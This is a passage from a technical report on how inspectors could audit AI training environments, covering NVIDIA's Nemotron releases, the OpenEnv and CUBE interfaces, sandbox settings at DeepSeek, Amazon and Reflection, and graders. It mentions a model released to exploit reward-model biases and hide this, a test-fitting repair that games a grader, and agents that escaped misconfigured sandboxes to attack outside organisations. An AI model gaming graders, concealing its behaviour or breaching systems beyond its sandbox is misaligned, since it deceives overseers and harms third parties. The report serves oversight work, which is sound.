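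The count of 21 is less precise than it looks. It includes exercises such as maths without tools, which belong at tier 0. It is unclear whether it also includes the environment for the next stage, in which the model repaired real code repositories over many turns. What counts as one environment also varies across the industry. Barber and Denain found that a coding environment often holds one task, while a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. Under the first convention, every task in the repository stage could add an environment to the count.

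NVIDIA's statements about how much it released also differ. According to the technical report, most of the environments are open in NeMo Gym. In the announcement, NVIDIA said it was releasing about 10 of 37 datasets, but its *nemotron-3-super-120b-a12b* model card states without qualification that the environments and datasets are released. NVIDIA may have released more data later, or the model card may be loosely worded. Ownership is probably one reason for gaps, since NVIDIA promised in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to release only the data it has the right to redistribute. A public collection may therefore lack the environments that a developer bought from vendors.

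The environments behind the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra are harder to find. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA first trained the model on a wide mix of environments and, in parallel, trained more than ten specialist models, called *teachers*. Ultra then attempted tasks itself while the relevant teacher scored each token, a process called *distillation*. The software-engineering teacher had practised in code repositories for up to 200 turns per episode. Ultra's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8% before distillation to 71.7% afterwards, close to the teacher's 72.5%. An inspector who examined only the settings for the distillation run might find the teacher's name but miss the environment it was trained in, so the search has to include the training history of every teacher.

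For office work, NVIDIA had a strong model attempt tasks from an outside supplier, AfterQuery. It then trained Ultra to imitate the recorded attempts and used them again during distillation. An inspector could confirm from AfterQuery's invoices that it delivered the tasks, but not that NVIDIA used them in these ways.

NVIDIA also trained both models with PivotRL, a method that exposes a gap in the two-part definition of an agentic environment. PivotRL starts from a recording of an expert completing a long task. It selects turns where the model's choice of action is uncertain, has the model produce one action, and rewards actions similar to the expert's. The exercise is at tier 0 because the model takes a single turn and its action changes nothing later. Yet NVIDIA used it on Super for programming, search, terminal work and customer conversations, and used similar single-turn exercises for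 most of the agentic tasks in Ultra's distillation. It therefore seems sensible to require developers to also declare recordings of agents at work and the environments that produced them.

NVIDIA released another batch of environments alongside Ultra. Its *Release Notes* for NeMo Gym list more than 70 additions, but these include popular benchmarks, so the number does not show how many environments Ultra trained in. The *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide also says that the published recipe does not fully replicate the real programme, which was substantially larger.

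Evidence about closed laboratories is much less specific. Barber and Denain describe a market that operates largely out of public view, and most of what they learned about the laboratories' practices came from unnamed interviewees. The prices and spending figures they report help establish that laboratories buy environments on a large scale. Those figures would not let an inspector identify a particular environment that Anthropic or OpenAI had trained on, whereas the NeMo Gym collection makes this possible for NVIDIA.

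### What a search can miss

Private copies are the simplest problem. Anyone can download a package from a public hub, rename it and change a few lines, and then neither its name nor its digest will match the original. The Hub's download total does not show who kept a copy or how they used it. An inspector with access to the developer's code could still search it for passages similar to the original.

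Other environments never become separate packages. Prime Intellect complains in its documentation that developers often tie environments to one training system. For single-answer maths, the environment may be just a list of problems and a scoring function inside the training code, which matters little under a rule about agents. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, is a more serious case. According to Prime Intellect's announcement of its training service, Cursor has begun training models with its own product as the environment. A search for packages labelled as environments might find nothing there, because the harness is the same software that customers use. The inspector would do better to start from the reward, because every reinforcement-learning run needs a score, and tracing the code that supplies it should lead to the tasks and tools.

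Public catalogues create the opposite error, since they may include environments that nobody has trained on. Hugging Face's *Environments* page, a catalogue for the OpenEnv framework, includes Echo, an environment for checking that software can connect. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are too buggy to be useful for training. A developer could also publish dozens of harmless environments it never used, and an inspector would need records of actual runs to distinguish them from the ones that trained its models.

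## Reading an environment's interface

An inspector can learn a lot about an environment from its *interface* before reading most of its code. The interface is the set of calls that training software needs to start an episode, pass on the model's actions and collect the score. A standard interface requires every environment author to supply the same calls.

Most current interfaces descend from Gym, a library that OpenAI released in 2016. A Gym environment has two main functions. Calling *reset* starts an episode and returns the first observation. Calling *step* with an action returns the next observation, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. Gymnasium, Gym's successor, splits that flag in two. An episode is *terminated* when it reaches an end defined by the task, such as losing a game, and *truncated* when something outside the task, usually a step limit, cuts it short. If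 nearly all the episodes in a log were truncated, an inspector would know that the model rarely ended them itself.

Authors can also register a Gymnasium environment in a catalogue. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by Tessl, the registration can specify the maximum number of steps per episode, the reward at which the task counts as complete, and whether the environment behaves unpredictably.

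### OpenEnv and the separation of control from tools

OpenEnv adapts Gym's pattern to language models. Meta and Hugging Face launched it in October 2025 (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025). The environment runs as a server inside a container, and the training program connects from outside. The program calls *reset* and *step*, as in Gym, and can also call *state*, which returns details of the current episode, such as its identifier and step count.

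Control of OpenEnv has moved away from its founders. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), coordination passed in June 2026 to a committee whose members include Meta's PyTorch group, NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and several startups. OpenEnv's documentation now also lists Microsoft. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Hugging Face had contributed OpenEnv to it. The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

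OpenEnv uses MCP to separate the training program's calls from the model's. The training program controls the episode through reset, step and state, while the model sees only a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. OpenEnv rejects any tool named reset, step, state or close. If the model could call reset, it might learn to abandon a failing attempt and start again. The separation also helps an inspector, because the tool list contains only what the model could do, without the calls that ran the training.

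The list can still mislead, because an author can offer different tools in different modes. OpenEnv's *Simulation vs Production Mode* describes a simulation mode, used for training and evaluation, in which every tool call passes through step so that the training program can count, reward and record it. In production mode, outside programs call the tools directly. In the guide's example, simulation mode offers a tool for scoring a candidate answer, and production mode offers one for looking up documents. An inspector who connected to the live service would see only the document lookup tool, so requesting the simulation list is important.

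Most OpenEnv environments did not yet use MCP when the project published its MCP tutorial. The chess, Wordle and web browsing environments each had their own action format, so an inspector has to read the action definition for each. In Wordle, an action is a single piece of text containing a five-letter guess.

OpenEnv also requires much less of authors in some places than its interface might suggest. Each package has a short settings file called a *manifest*. In one copy of OpenEnv's Echo environment on Hugging Face, the manifest has six entries: the specification version, the environment's name, the kind of hosting, the server software, the program to start and the port it uses. These are enough to launch the environment, but they don't describe its tools, grader or purpose. The grader may not be in the package, since OpenEnv leaves the definition of rewards to other libraries. An inspector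 who sees `step` return a reward still has to find the code that calculated it.

### CUBE's four layers

In *CUBE*, Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) object that every new benchmark needs a separate adapter for every platform that runs it. Their proposed standard, Common Unified Benchmark Environments, lets a benchmark's author wrap it once for evaluation, training or data generation. The standard divides the interface into four layers.

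The *task* layer covers a single attempt. `tools/list` returns the actions available to the model, and `tools/call` carries one out. The harness uses `cube/reset` to restart the task, with an optional seed that fixes any random choices, and `cube/evaluate` to get the current observation, the reward and Gymnasium's two end-of-episode flags. An optional call gives the harness privileged information, which can include the grader's source code or the correct answer. This information is meant to help an automated judge work out why a model failed, but it would also save an inspector time.

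CUBE builds on MCP partly because Gym's step function makes the model wait for each action to finish. With MCP, a model can start several web searches and plan its next move while they run. One reply can then start many actions, so an inspector would have to count the calls in the log.

The *benchmark* layer lists the tasks, starts them and manages anything they share, such as a set of imitation websites. This helps in deciding what counts as one environment. The WebArena-Verified package on PyPI, the public Python package index, contains 812 web tasks. An inventory could record it as one benchmark with 812 tasks, so that a developer who split it into 812 entries would not appear to have a larger programme.

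The *package* layer covers installation. Authors specify the containers or virtual machines a benchmark needs, and whoever runs it supplies them. Authors must also provide default tools, even for benchmarks that originally let users choose their own.

The *registry* layer is a public catalogue that points to packages without storing them. Each entry in the proposal has twelve fields. Six identify the package: its ID, name, version, authors, any related research paper and the name under which to install it. One gives the licence for the tasks, and another holds warnings about content such as cloned websites. The remaining four are the most useful to an inspector:

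- *Runtime type* gives the kind of machine or container, or records that the benchmark uses the live internet.
- *Hardware* gives the memory, disk space and graphics processor required.
- *Task count* gives the number of tasks.
- *Compliance badges* record tests that the package has passed, such as one for keeping tasks isolated from each other.

The working registry differs somewhat from the proposal. According to AI Alliance's *CUBE Registry*, automated checks install the package, query its interface and fill in several fields, including the task count and available actions. An inspector can give these fields more weight than the licences and test scores, which contributors report themselves.

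### Running an environment without a model

CUBE requires every package to include a few *debug tasks* and a *debug agent*, a script guaranteed to solve them. For the calendar bug, the script might send one command to correct the faulty line and another to run the program on 29 February. The harness then calls the grader and checks that the reward is 1. According to AI Alliance's *CUBE Standard*, a single command runs this test for every debug task in a package.

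A third party can therefore watch a complete episode without access to the developer's model. An inspector could record which files change, whether the sandbox contacts other computers and what the harness returns after each action. Those observations would establish whether the environment has persistent state and some of the other features that separate the tiers.

A grader that always returned 1 would pass this test, so an inspector should run the script again without the command that fixes the bug and check that the reward falls. The author also chooses the debug tasks and could choose unusually harmless ones. An inspector could instead pick tasks at random and require the developer to supply a scripted solution to each.

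CUBE's stress tests run many tasks at once. They check that tasks stay isolated, that the package stays within its declared hardware limits, and that resetting a task repeatedly has the same effect as resetting it once. The last check is relevant to whether changes outlast an episode, which would put an environment in tier 4. But passing it shows only that the reset works, and a developer could still skip the reset and let the model return to its earlier files.

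An entry can appear in the registry before anyone has run it successfully. It must first pass checks of ownership and basic compliance, and a review by a language model. A failed debug run doesn't block entry, because many benchmarks need more disk space or a different kind of machine than the free test computers offer. The full stress test runs on cloud machines after the entry is added, and an entry that fails is marked "degraded" but not removed. The registry's entry requirements mention only a debug task, while a separate field records whether a debug agent exists, so an inspector should check both fields before counting on a test run.

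### Two interfaces side by side

Suppose a developer wraps two environments in CUBE. One sets maths problems with a single answer, and the other trains a model to repair code repositories. The repair environment resembles SWE-bench, which Lacoste and colleagues describe as giving each task its own container and letting the model work through a terminal.

| Field or call | Single-answer maths | Repository repair | What an inspector may conclude |
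|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime type | Docker container | Docker container | Nothing about whether either is agentic |
| Hardware | Little memory or disk | Much more disk, for the task images | A weak sign that the second has a larger world to act in |
| Task count | 5,000 | 500 | The size of each collection, but not the difficulty or length of a task |
| tools/list | Submit an answer | Run a shell command | The first model can only answer; the second can do whatever its sandbox allows |
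| cube/reset | The full problem | A bug report and the location of the code | The second model probably has to look for information |
| Result of the first action | The end of the episode | The command's output | The first has one turn; the second can have several |
| cube/evaluate | 1 for the right answer, otherwise 0 | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 | Nothing, since the scores look the same |
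| Debug agent | One submission | One or more commands, including an edit | The second lets the model change files that the grader depends on |

The rows for the calls are the most informative, especially the result of the first action. An inspector could not tell the two environments apart from the registry fields alone, because a container, a task count and a hardware requirement could belong to either.

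The length of the debug agent's script is a poor guide to how long the model works in training. A script with the fix already written in can apply it in one command, whereas a model might need a hundred commands to find it. The script does show that edits persist until grading, which is enough for tier 3 if the model has at least two turns.

Public collections include both single-step and agentic environments. OpenEnv's catalogue has single-step puzzles from Reasoning Gym and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Hugging Face's *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) found the same range on Prime Intellect's hub, which has both AIME-25, a set of competition maths questions, and Terminal-Bench. Following a standard called an "agent" interface is therefore no reason to classify an environment as agentic.

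### What an interface can hide

A tool list is most helpful when each tool does one thing. If the list for a customer-service environment includes "look up order" and "issue refund", an inspector can see what the model may read and change. An inspector learns almost nothing from "run a shell command", because a model with a shell can edit a spreadsheet, search a disk, install software or attack another machine, depending on what the sandbox permits. Amazon's coding environment had only this tool. The inspector has to examine the container and its network settings to find out what the model could do with the shell.

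The listed tools may also differ from those the developer used. CUBE lets whoever starts a benchmark replace its default tools through a setting called tool_config. This is useful for comparing two ways of controlling a browser, but it means a package listed with a read-only search tool could have run with a tool that submits forms. An inspector should compare the registry's list with the run's settings.

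Even an accurate list can leave out most of what makes a task difficult. Turing, a company that builds training data, created Calendar Gym, an environment in which a model schedules meetings with a limited view of other people's calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that models succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. A change in wording can give the model something it has to find out, even if the interface stays the same.

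The number of steps can also be misleading. NVIDIA's *Resources Server APIs* warns that environments may use a call named /step in different ways. In Aviary, one such call accepts a list of actions, while in ToolSandbox it accepts either tool calls or a reply to a simulated user. A limit of ten steps could therefore permit ten actions in one environment and hundreds in another. In an alphabetical-sorting environment on Prime Intellect's hub, the number of turns varies randomly between one and three, so the interface alone is not enough to classify all its episodes as single-turn or all as multi-turn.

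### Gaps between the competing standards

CUBE's rivals include Harbor, which grew out of Terminal-Bench; AgentBeats, which came from competitions between agents; and verifiers, the library that supports Prime Intellect's hub. The table's descriptions of Harbor and AgentBeats come from Lacoste and colleagues, who are promoting CUBE as an alternative to both.

| Standard | What an author supplies | What an inspector may still lack |
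|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv | A server with reset, step and state, and formats for actions and observations | The grader, if it is in another package |
| CUBE | Default tools, evaluation calls, resource needs and a debug agent | A step limit and the tools chosen for a particular run |
| NeMo Gym | A manifest covering datasets, rewards and software components | A uniform meaning for calls such as /step |
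| Harbor | A settings file, an instruction, a container recipe and a test script | The tools built into the coding agent that attempts the task |
| AgentBeats | A judge agent that assesses other agents | A fixed grading procedure, if the judge uses a language model |
| verifiers | A Python package with data, a harness and scoring rules | The number of turns, if it varies with the data |

CUBE also covered far less than some of these. In March 2026, Lacoste and colleagues counted nine CUBE packages, more than 250 AgentBeats benchmarks and more than 40 NeMo Gym environments. CUBE's developers still label it alpha, and OpenEnv's documentation warns that its interface may change. A regulator that wrote either interface into law now would probably have to revise the law soon.

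NVIDIA's NeMo Gym comes closest to recording what an inspector wants. In its manifest, defined in *nemo_gym.environment.manifest*, authors label each dataset as training, validation, benchmark or example data. Four other fields, optional by default, record whether the environment keeps state during a session, whether a session is a whole episode or a single step, how grading works and which sandbox the environment uses. The "training" label shows that the author intended the dataset for training, but not whether any developer trained on it.

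CUBE's registry has no field for training use, which is understandable in a catalogue for finding benchmarks. An author usually writes the entry before anyone has downloaded the package and cannot know what later users do with it. The developer that trains the model would have to supply this information and update it after each run. A declaration would thus combine the author's one-time description of the environment with a changing record of its use.

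### Fields to add and the cost of declaring

A CUBE entry would need at least these additions to be useful under a tool-only rule:

- the models that trained in the environment, the dates, and whether the developer used it for reinforcement learning, imitation, distillation or only evaluation
- the tools available in those runs, with a note of which ones can change data
- the maximum number of turns and actions per episode, and whether any episodes are linked
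- what persists between turns and between episodes
- which outside computers the model could reach
- the grader's location and digest (a hash that changes if the file changes)

Few of these would be new. Gymnasium already has a field for the step limit, and NeMo Gym has one for state. Gym Anything's *Spec Reference*, which documents another environment format, includes fields for security settings, user accounts and *mounts*, the outside folders that a sandbox can open. The record of actual use is the main item that CUBE, OpenEnv and NeMo Gym all lack.

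A common standard could make such a declaration take much less work. Connecting five platforms to 300 benchmarks takes 1,500 adapters if each pair needs its own, but only 305 if each platform and each benchmark needs just one for a shared interface. An inspector who visits several developers faces a similar problem, because every private format takes time to learn and gives the developer another chance to describe things confusingly. CUBE's tools already generate most of a registry entry from a package's existing files. A developer that used them for its own work could produce much of a declaration with little extra effort, and the inspector could run the same tests on every package.

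The largest developers may have little reason to join OpenEnv. Its committee does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Hugging Face observes that frontier laboratories train their models to work with their own harnesses. Vendors could still spread a standard. OpenEnv lists Surge AI, Turing and Scale AI among its supporters, and a vendor that sells to several laboratories would save work by delivering every environment in one format.

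A more serious objection to a regulator promoting a common interface is that doing so would help developers build general autonomous agents, which the government may want to prevent. An interface that makes environments easy to inspect also makes them easy to combine in training, and Lacoste and colleagues want CUBE to help researchers build generalist agents.

The regulator could avoid most of this by standardising the declaration but not the interface. Each developer would write one program to convert its internal records into the required fields, without having to make its environments work on anyone else's platform. Inspectors would then be unable to run every environment with the same commands. To keep the benefits of the debug agent, the rule would have to require each developer to provide a working test setup and scripted solutions for tasks the inspector selects.

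## Reading container images and sandbox settings

When a model's only tool is a shell, an inspector learns little from the tool list and has to look at the sandbox itself. Most of its files come from the container image, and the request that created the sandbox sets its limits on memory, time and network access.

### What an image contains

An image is a stack of *layers*. Each layer is an archive of files that adds to or changes the layers below. For the calendar task, the bottom layer might contain a small Linux system, the next Python, and the top one the calendar program. A later layer can hide a file without removing it from the earlier layer, so an inspector should unpack every layer separately. A settings file gives the default start command, user, working directory and environment variables. The *manifest* lists the settings file and the layers by digest, and the manifest's own digest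 identifies the whole image.

People often refer to an image by a *tag*, a readable label that its owner can move to another image at any time. Two records with the same tag may therefore refer to different files. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service for training coding agents. The team used digests in all its runs to be sure that the model's attempt and the grading took place in identical images. A declaration should also identify images by digest, which the developer can then sign.

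The clearest signs of agent training are a code repository set to an old commit (a saved version), tests missing from the repository at that commit, a small server that accepts commands from outside, and a coding harness. Developers often make repair tasks from already fixed bugs, so the repository has to predate the fix and the tests usually come from after it. The server lets a program elsewhere run commands in the sandbox, and the harness suggests that the program is a language model. None of these signs is conclusive alone, since programmers often rebuild old versions of software for other reasons. The start command is a weaker clue because whoever launches the container can replace it. A container for ordinary testing usually runs the tests and exits, while an agent's sandbox starts a server and waits.

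An inspector who reads only the stored images may find nothing but the repository. Amazon, for example, leaves its task images unmodified and mounts the command server when the sandbox starts. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei training framework that mounts the coding agent and grading tools in a similar way. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, assembles many of its sandboxes from three parts when it creates them: a base image with the operating system, a *workspace* with the task's code, and *toolkits* such as the company's own coding harness. DeepSeek therefore doesn't have to rebuild thousands of images whenever it updates a toolkit. In one week, 67.8% of its sandboxes needed a workspace or toolkit on top of the base image. For these sandboxes, the image name doesn't identify everything the model had available, so an inspector needs the list of layers and mounts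 for each launch.

A snapshot's contents also depend on when it is taken. Like the Amazon coding setup in the first section, LEGO-RL withholds the tests until grading, and it also hides the repository's history while the model works. A snapshot taken mid-attempt could lack both, so an inspector should also ask for one from the grading stage.

### A sandbox request, field by field

DeepSeek's platform is the best documented of these systems. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that it has handled all the sandbox work for the company's reinforcement learning and evaluation from version 3.2 of its model to version 4.1. They include a short sample request for a container.

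The image name ends in "sphinx-9658:official". Sphinx is a program for producing documentation, and the number looks like a task identifier from SWE-bench Verified. Yan and colleagues mention a task from that benchmark called sphinx-8475. The sandbox may have been used for training as well as evaluation, because Amazon used tasks from the same benchmark in 122 training runs. "Official" is a tag, so it doesn't identify the exact files in the image.

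The request sets limits of 4,096 megabytes of memory and four processor cores. Many jobs would fit within these limits, so actual use is more informative. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of their requested processor capacity on average, because a sandbox sits idle while the model generates its next action. In a sample of Amazon's runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. Short bursts of activity separated by pauses are a fairly good sign of an agent, whereas a test suite usually keeps the processor busy until it finishes.

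The idle timeout is 300, presumably in seconds, so the sandbox would stay up for five minutes without a command. Edited files, installed packages and running services persist between commands. The median container lasted 17.4 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted more than three hours. A timeout like this allows several turns, but an inspector would need the command log to confirm that the model took them.

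The network rules allow PyPI and block npm, its JavaScript counterpart. DeepSeek sets its rules by domain or by mirror service, so the model may have had access to the live PyPI site or to an internal copy. Reflection, an American AI company, also sends package requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An inventory should record whether the model could reach the live site or a copy.

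The initial user is root, the administrator account, so the model can install software and alter most files in the sandbox. Many ordinary containers run as root, so this is weak evidence of training. DeepSeek also uses a separate security profile, not shown in the request, that blocks even root from some files and internal channels.

The request doesn't include a model, grader or purpose. The same form is used for training, evaluation and building new tasks, so an inspector has to look at the records around it. DeepSeek authenticates every caller and organises access by project, which should narrow down who requested a sandbox. All requests from the training machines to the sandboxes pass through one gateway, which is a natural place to keep a log. When a training job loses its graphics processors to other work, the training software also has DSec pause every sandbox that belongs to the job.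 If a few thousand sandboxes paused just as a training job stopped, they very probably belonged to it.

### What the choice of sandbox suggests

DSec has four kinds of sandbox, which its engineers call backends, and the caller must choose one. The tiers in the last column come from the second section. They apply if the model takes several turns in the last three cases and cannot affect real systems outside the sandbox.

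| Backend | How it works | Typical tasks | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Runs code in a container that already exists, then clears up | Competition programming, compiling, code for graphics processors | 0 or 1 |
| Container | Has its own files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system | Software repair, general tool use | 3 |
| MicroVM | A slimmed-down virtual machine with its own kernel | Security exercises, some use of graphical desktops | 3 |
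| Full virtual machine | A complete computer with an ordinary operating system | Android apps, programs that need graphics | 3 |

The type of sandbox is good evidence about a task only within one company's system. Reflection first ran every sandbox under gVisor, software that stands between a program and the kernel. It moved some tasks to microVMs because those tasks had compatibility problems under gVisor, so a microVM there may only mean that the task had a complicated setup. Amazon uses ordinary containers for its training sandboxes, partly because microVMs would need either bare-metal machines or virtual machines nested inside others. A security exercise might therefore run in a microVM at DeepSeek and a container at Amazon. DeepSeek also runs its containers inside virtual machines as an extra barrier, so a virtual machine on one of its servers doesn't show that the task required one.

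A sandbox can also use several images. Some of Reflection's tasks have one container for the agent and others for services that the agent can use but should not modify directly. In a customer-service task, for example, the agent's image might contain almost nothing of interest, while a second image holds the customer database.

### Counting sandboxes, images and environments

An inspector could examine only a sample of a large developer's sandboxes. One unit of DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox system, has about 160 machines and creates some 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to about 380,000 running at once. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes, and DeepSeek operates several such units. Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, using sandboxes spread over more than 20 clusters and two cloud companies.

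These totals are a poor guide to how many environments a developer has. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes in two weeks for its 122 training runs, but each run used only 24 to 88 task images. The totals also don't equal the number of attempts, because by Yan and colleagues' counts, about 1.24 million of the sandboxes hosted a model's attempt and the other 1.89 million were for grading. In a smaller test, Amazon created 891 grading sandboxes, most of them in advance, and never used 450 of them.

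Counting images can also understate the number of environments. In one week, DeepSeek's microVMs used two base images and 53,590 workspaces. Counting only the base images would give two environments, although the workspaces held tens of thousands of tasks. DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces that week.

Repeated use of an image is an unreliable sign of training. The group comparison described in the first section needs several attempts at the same task, and Amazon's runs usually made eight. In one set of runs, about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous one. But in DeepSeek's data, the median container image served only three sandboxes within a job, and the median microVM image only one, so a search for batches of eight would miss much of that activity. It would also pick up evaluations, because testers often repeat a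 task to get a more reliable score.

DeepSeek keeps container image data in shared storage and loads it only when a program reads it, so a copy of one machine's disk could lack most of the image. Sampled containers read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data. DeepSeek also converts images to a different file format and merges some of their layers. The converted files will have new digests, so an inspector who wants to match them to an outside record also needs the original manifest. Reflection gives its task vendors the same base images that it uses itself, so shared layers could help link a vendor's delivery to Reflection's image store.

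DeepSeek also has agents build many of its environments. An agent installs software and prepares files in a running sandbox, and DSec saves the changes as a snapshot from which it can start new sandboxes, so there may be no written recipe for an inspector to read. Huang and colleagues say that the builders and the agents that later attempt the tasks use separate accounts, so account records could distinguish construction from use. DeepSeek's researchers also built an internal platform that tracks the environments, checks their quality and exports them in standard formats for training and evaluation. An inspector should ask for its records early, since they are probably the closest thing DeepSeek has to an inventory of its environments.

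Even careful operators may be unable to reconstruct afterwards which source versions and image digests each workload used. Yan and colleagues launched their sandboxes by digest, but acknowledge that their records lack a complete list. A rule that relied on digests would have to require developers to save them at the time of each run.

### Declared and effective settings

A *declared* setting is what the request or label specifies, and an *effective* setting is what the sandbox enforces. Amazon found a mismatch between the two in a live check. All six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the launching software installed the block. An inspector who read only the labels would have wrongly recorded all six as isolated. The software now applies the label only if it also installs the corresponding rules.

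The gap can have serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents in a supposedly isolated security evaluation had probably attacked Hugging Face (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

Amazon now runs a small test program inside each grading sandbox before grading starts. It compares the network access, processor and memory limits, user, time limit and a few other settings with the declared ones. Any setting that nobody declared, or that the program can't read, remains unverified. Developers have their own reasons to run such checks, since a wrong network setting can leave a model with no reward for correct work. When Yan and colleagues graded 500 known-correct solutions under different conditions, 15 passed under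 some and failed under others, 11 of them because outbound traffic was blocked. An inspector could ask for the results of these checks, or run a similar program on sandboxes the inspector chooses.

A check of a sandbox's network rules at the start of an episode may not hold for the whole episode. DeepSeek can change the rules during a task, for instance to allow package downloads during setup and block them afterwards. A traffic log covers the whole episode, but systems differ in what they log. Reflection routes permitted traffic through a shared service that keeps request logs for each sandbox, so an inspector could compare the rules with the actual connections. Amazon's service controls who may send commands to a sandbox but doesn't log those requests, so an inspector could test the current controls but would have to look elsewhere for evidence of past use.

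### False positives and false negatives

The first three cases in the table can look like agent training when they are something else. The last two can hide it.

| Case | Why it misleads | What separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software testing | The image contains a repository and tests | A fixed script runs once and exits, with no calls to a model |
| A code interpreter in a product | A model runs commands in a sandbox that keeps its files | The requests come from users' sessions, and no grader runs afterwards |
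| Evaluation | The image, harness and grader can all be identical | The rollouts do not lead to a weight update |
| Short stateless calls | Each call looks like an unrelated job in a general-purpose container | The harness's logs link several calls to one episode |
| Images built at run time | The image store has no entry before the run | The task files include a build recipe, and the logs show a build step |

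The label "product" is only weak evidence that a sandbox isn't used for training. Before building its own service, the Amazon team ran training on the company's commercial code interpreter, which then offered one sandbox size and no custom images. The interpreter had trouble handling the volume, with requests to close sessions reaching about 117 per second against a default limit of 30. A cloud provider's usage records could reveal this kind of training, because few products open and close so many sessions in bursts for one customer.

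For evaluation, the best evidence is outside the sandbox. LEGO-RL sends every call from the harness to the model through a proxy, which records everything an optimizer needs from a rollout, as listed in the first section, except the reward. A proxy like this is evidence that somebody prepared the system for training, though it can stay in place during a test.

Inspectors are most likely to miss a long episode when it runs through stateless function calls. In DSec, these calls bypass the components that run commands in the other sandboxes. They also reuse existing containers, so a search for newly created sandboxes would not find them. A developer could also split up a long episode, as in the second section, by keeping the task's files in the harness and sending them with each call. The sandbox records would then show only short, separate jobs. An inspector who finds heavy use of function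 calls should therefore ask for the harness logs before assigning the work to a low tier.

Images built at run time are less of a concern for inspectors in large training runs, because building them is slow. With LEGO-RL, setting up a sandbox took a median of 36.2 seconds when the system built the image on the spot and 1.04 seconds when it used a prebuilt image. A developer that starts thousands of sandboxes at a time therefore has a strong reason to store its images, where an inspector can find them.

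## Reading the grader

An inspector can learn from a sandbox what a model was able to do, and from the grader which actions earned reward. Some graders are short programs that any programmer could follow. An example in OpenEnv's documentation gives 0 to code that doesn't compile or passes fewer than half the tests. For the rest, 70% of the score comes from the tests and 30% from style. An inspector who read this grader would know that training with it rewarded tidy code but didn't directly reward fast code.

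### Kinds of grader

Most graders belong to one of five kinds, or combine several.

| Kind | What it examines | What a high score shows | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer match | A final answer, against a stored one | The model gave the right answer | A lucky guess scores as well as a sound solution |
| Unit tests | How code behaves when it runs | The code works on the tested cases | Code can fit the tests without solving the problem |
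| Database comparison | Stored records before and after the attempt | The expected records changed | A valid alternative may fail, and a side effect may go unnoticed |
| Rubric scored by a model | A text, picture or record, against written criteria | The judging model thought it met the criteria | Another judge might disagree |
| Learned reward model | An output, using a network trained on people's preferences | The output resembles what people preferred | Nobody can read its biases in the source code |

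A learned reward model is a set of weights, so it brings back the problem that inspecting environments was meant to avoid. An inspector could only test it on chosen examples and look for patterns in the scores. Its biases can matter a lot. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits such biases and conceals doing so.

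*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking a result by how far to trust the score, with formal proof checkers at the top, executable tests below them and a model's opinion near the bottom. For a tool-only rule, it matters more whether the score depends on text the model submitted or on a change the model made.

Unit tests can score either a text or a change to the environment, so the kind of grader doesn't settle which is being scored. In a single-turn coding task, they run on code the model wrote as its answer, while in the calendar task they run on files that the model's own commands altered. The inspector should check the grader's input. If the grader receives only the final message, it scores a text. If it opens the sandbox or the database, it probably scores a change, although the harness may have made that change by applying an edit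 the model wrote out.

ClawEnvKit, which generates practice environments for digital assistants, explicitly separates the two. Li and colleagues sort its checks by what the model did, what it said and what files it created. The first group relies on the server's log, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming to have sent an email. They also limit the judging model to 55% of the score, which means it could determine more than half, although they say the limit keeps most of every score deterministic.

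### One sandbox with two graders

Suppose a developer tells a model to find out why the calendar program rejects 29 February, repair it and explain the fault. The sandbox, tools and instruction stay the same, but the developer has two graders. The *explanation grader* compares the final message with a correct description of the bug. The *repair grader* ignores the message and runs the tests on the repository. Three attempts might score as follows:

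| Attempt | Explanation grader | Repair grader |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the faulty line correctly but leaves the file alone | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs the line and writes only "done" | 0 | 1 |
| Adds an exception for the one leap day in the tests and gives a wrong explanation | 0 | 1 |

If these three attempts formed a group, training with the explanation grader would make the first more probable and the other two less probable. Training with the repair grader would do the reverse. An inspector could not tell from the container image, tool list or network settings which grader the developer used.

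An inspector can infer from the repair grader that the model earned reward by altering files. If the model had at least two turns, the environment is at tier 3. The inspector cannot infer that the model learned to repair programs properly, because the third attempt gets full marks.

An environment with the explanation grader can also belong at tier 3. The opposite mistake is possible here because a system that explains bugs sounds like a tool. The model may have spent fifty turns searching the code, and if it edited the program to test an idea, later turns depended on that edit. With read-only files, the environment would drop to tier 2, which still counts as agentic. Amazon's question-answering environment is a real example of agentic training in which the grader scores text, so a text grader is no evidence that training was not agentic. Better evidence comes from a grader that scores the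 model's own changes to a sandbox, which is a good sign of agentic training.

### Evidence on how well graders work

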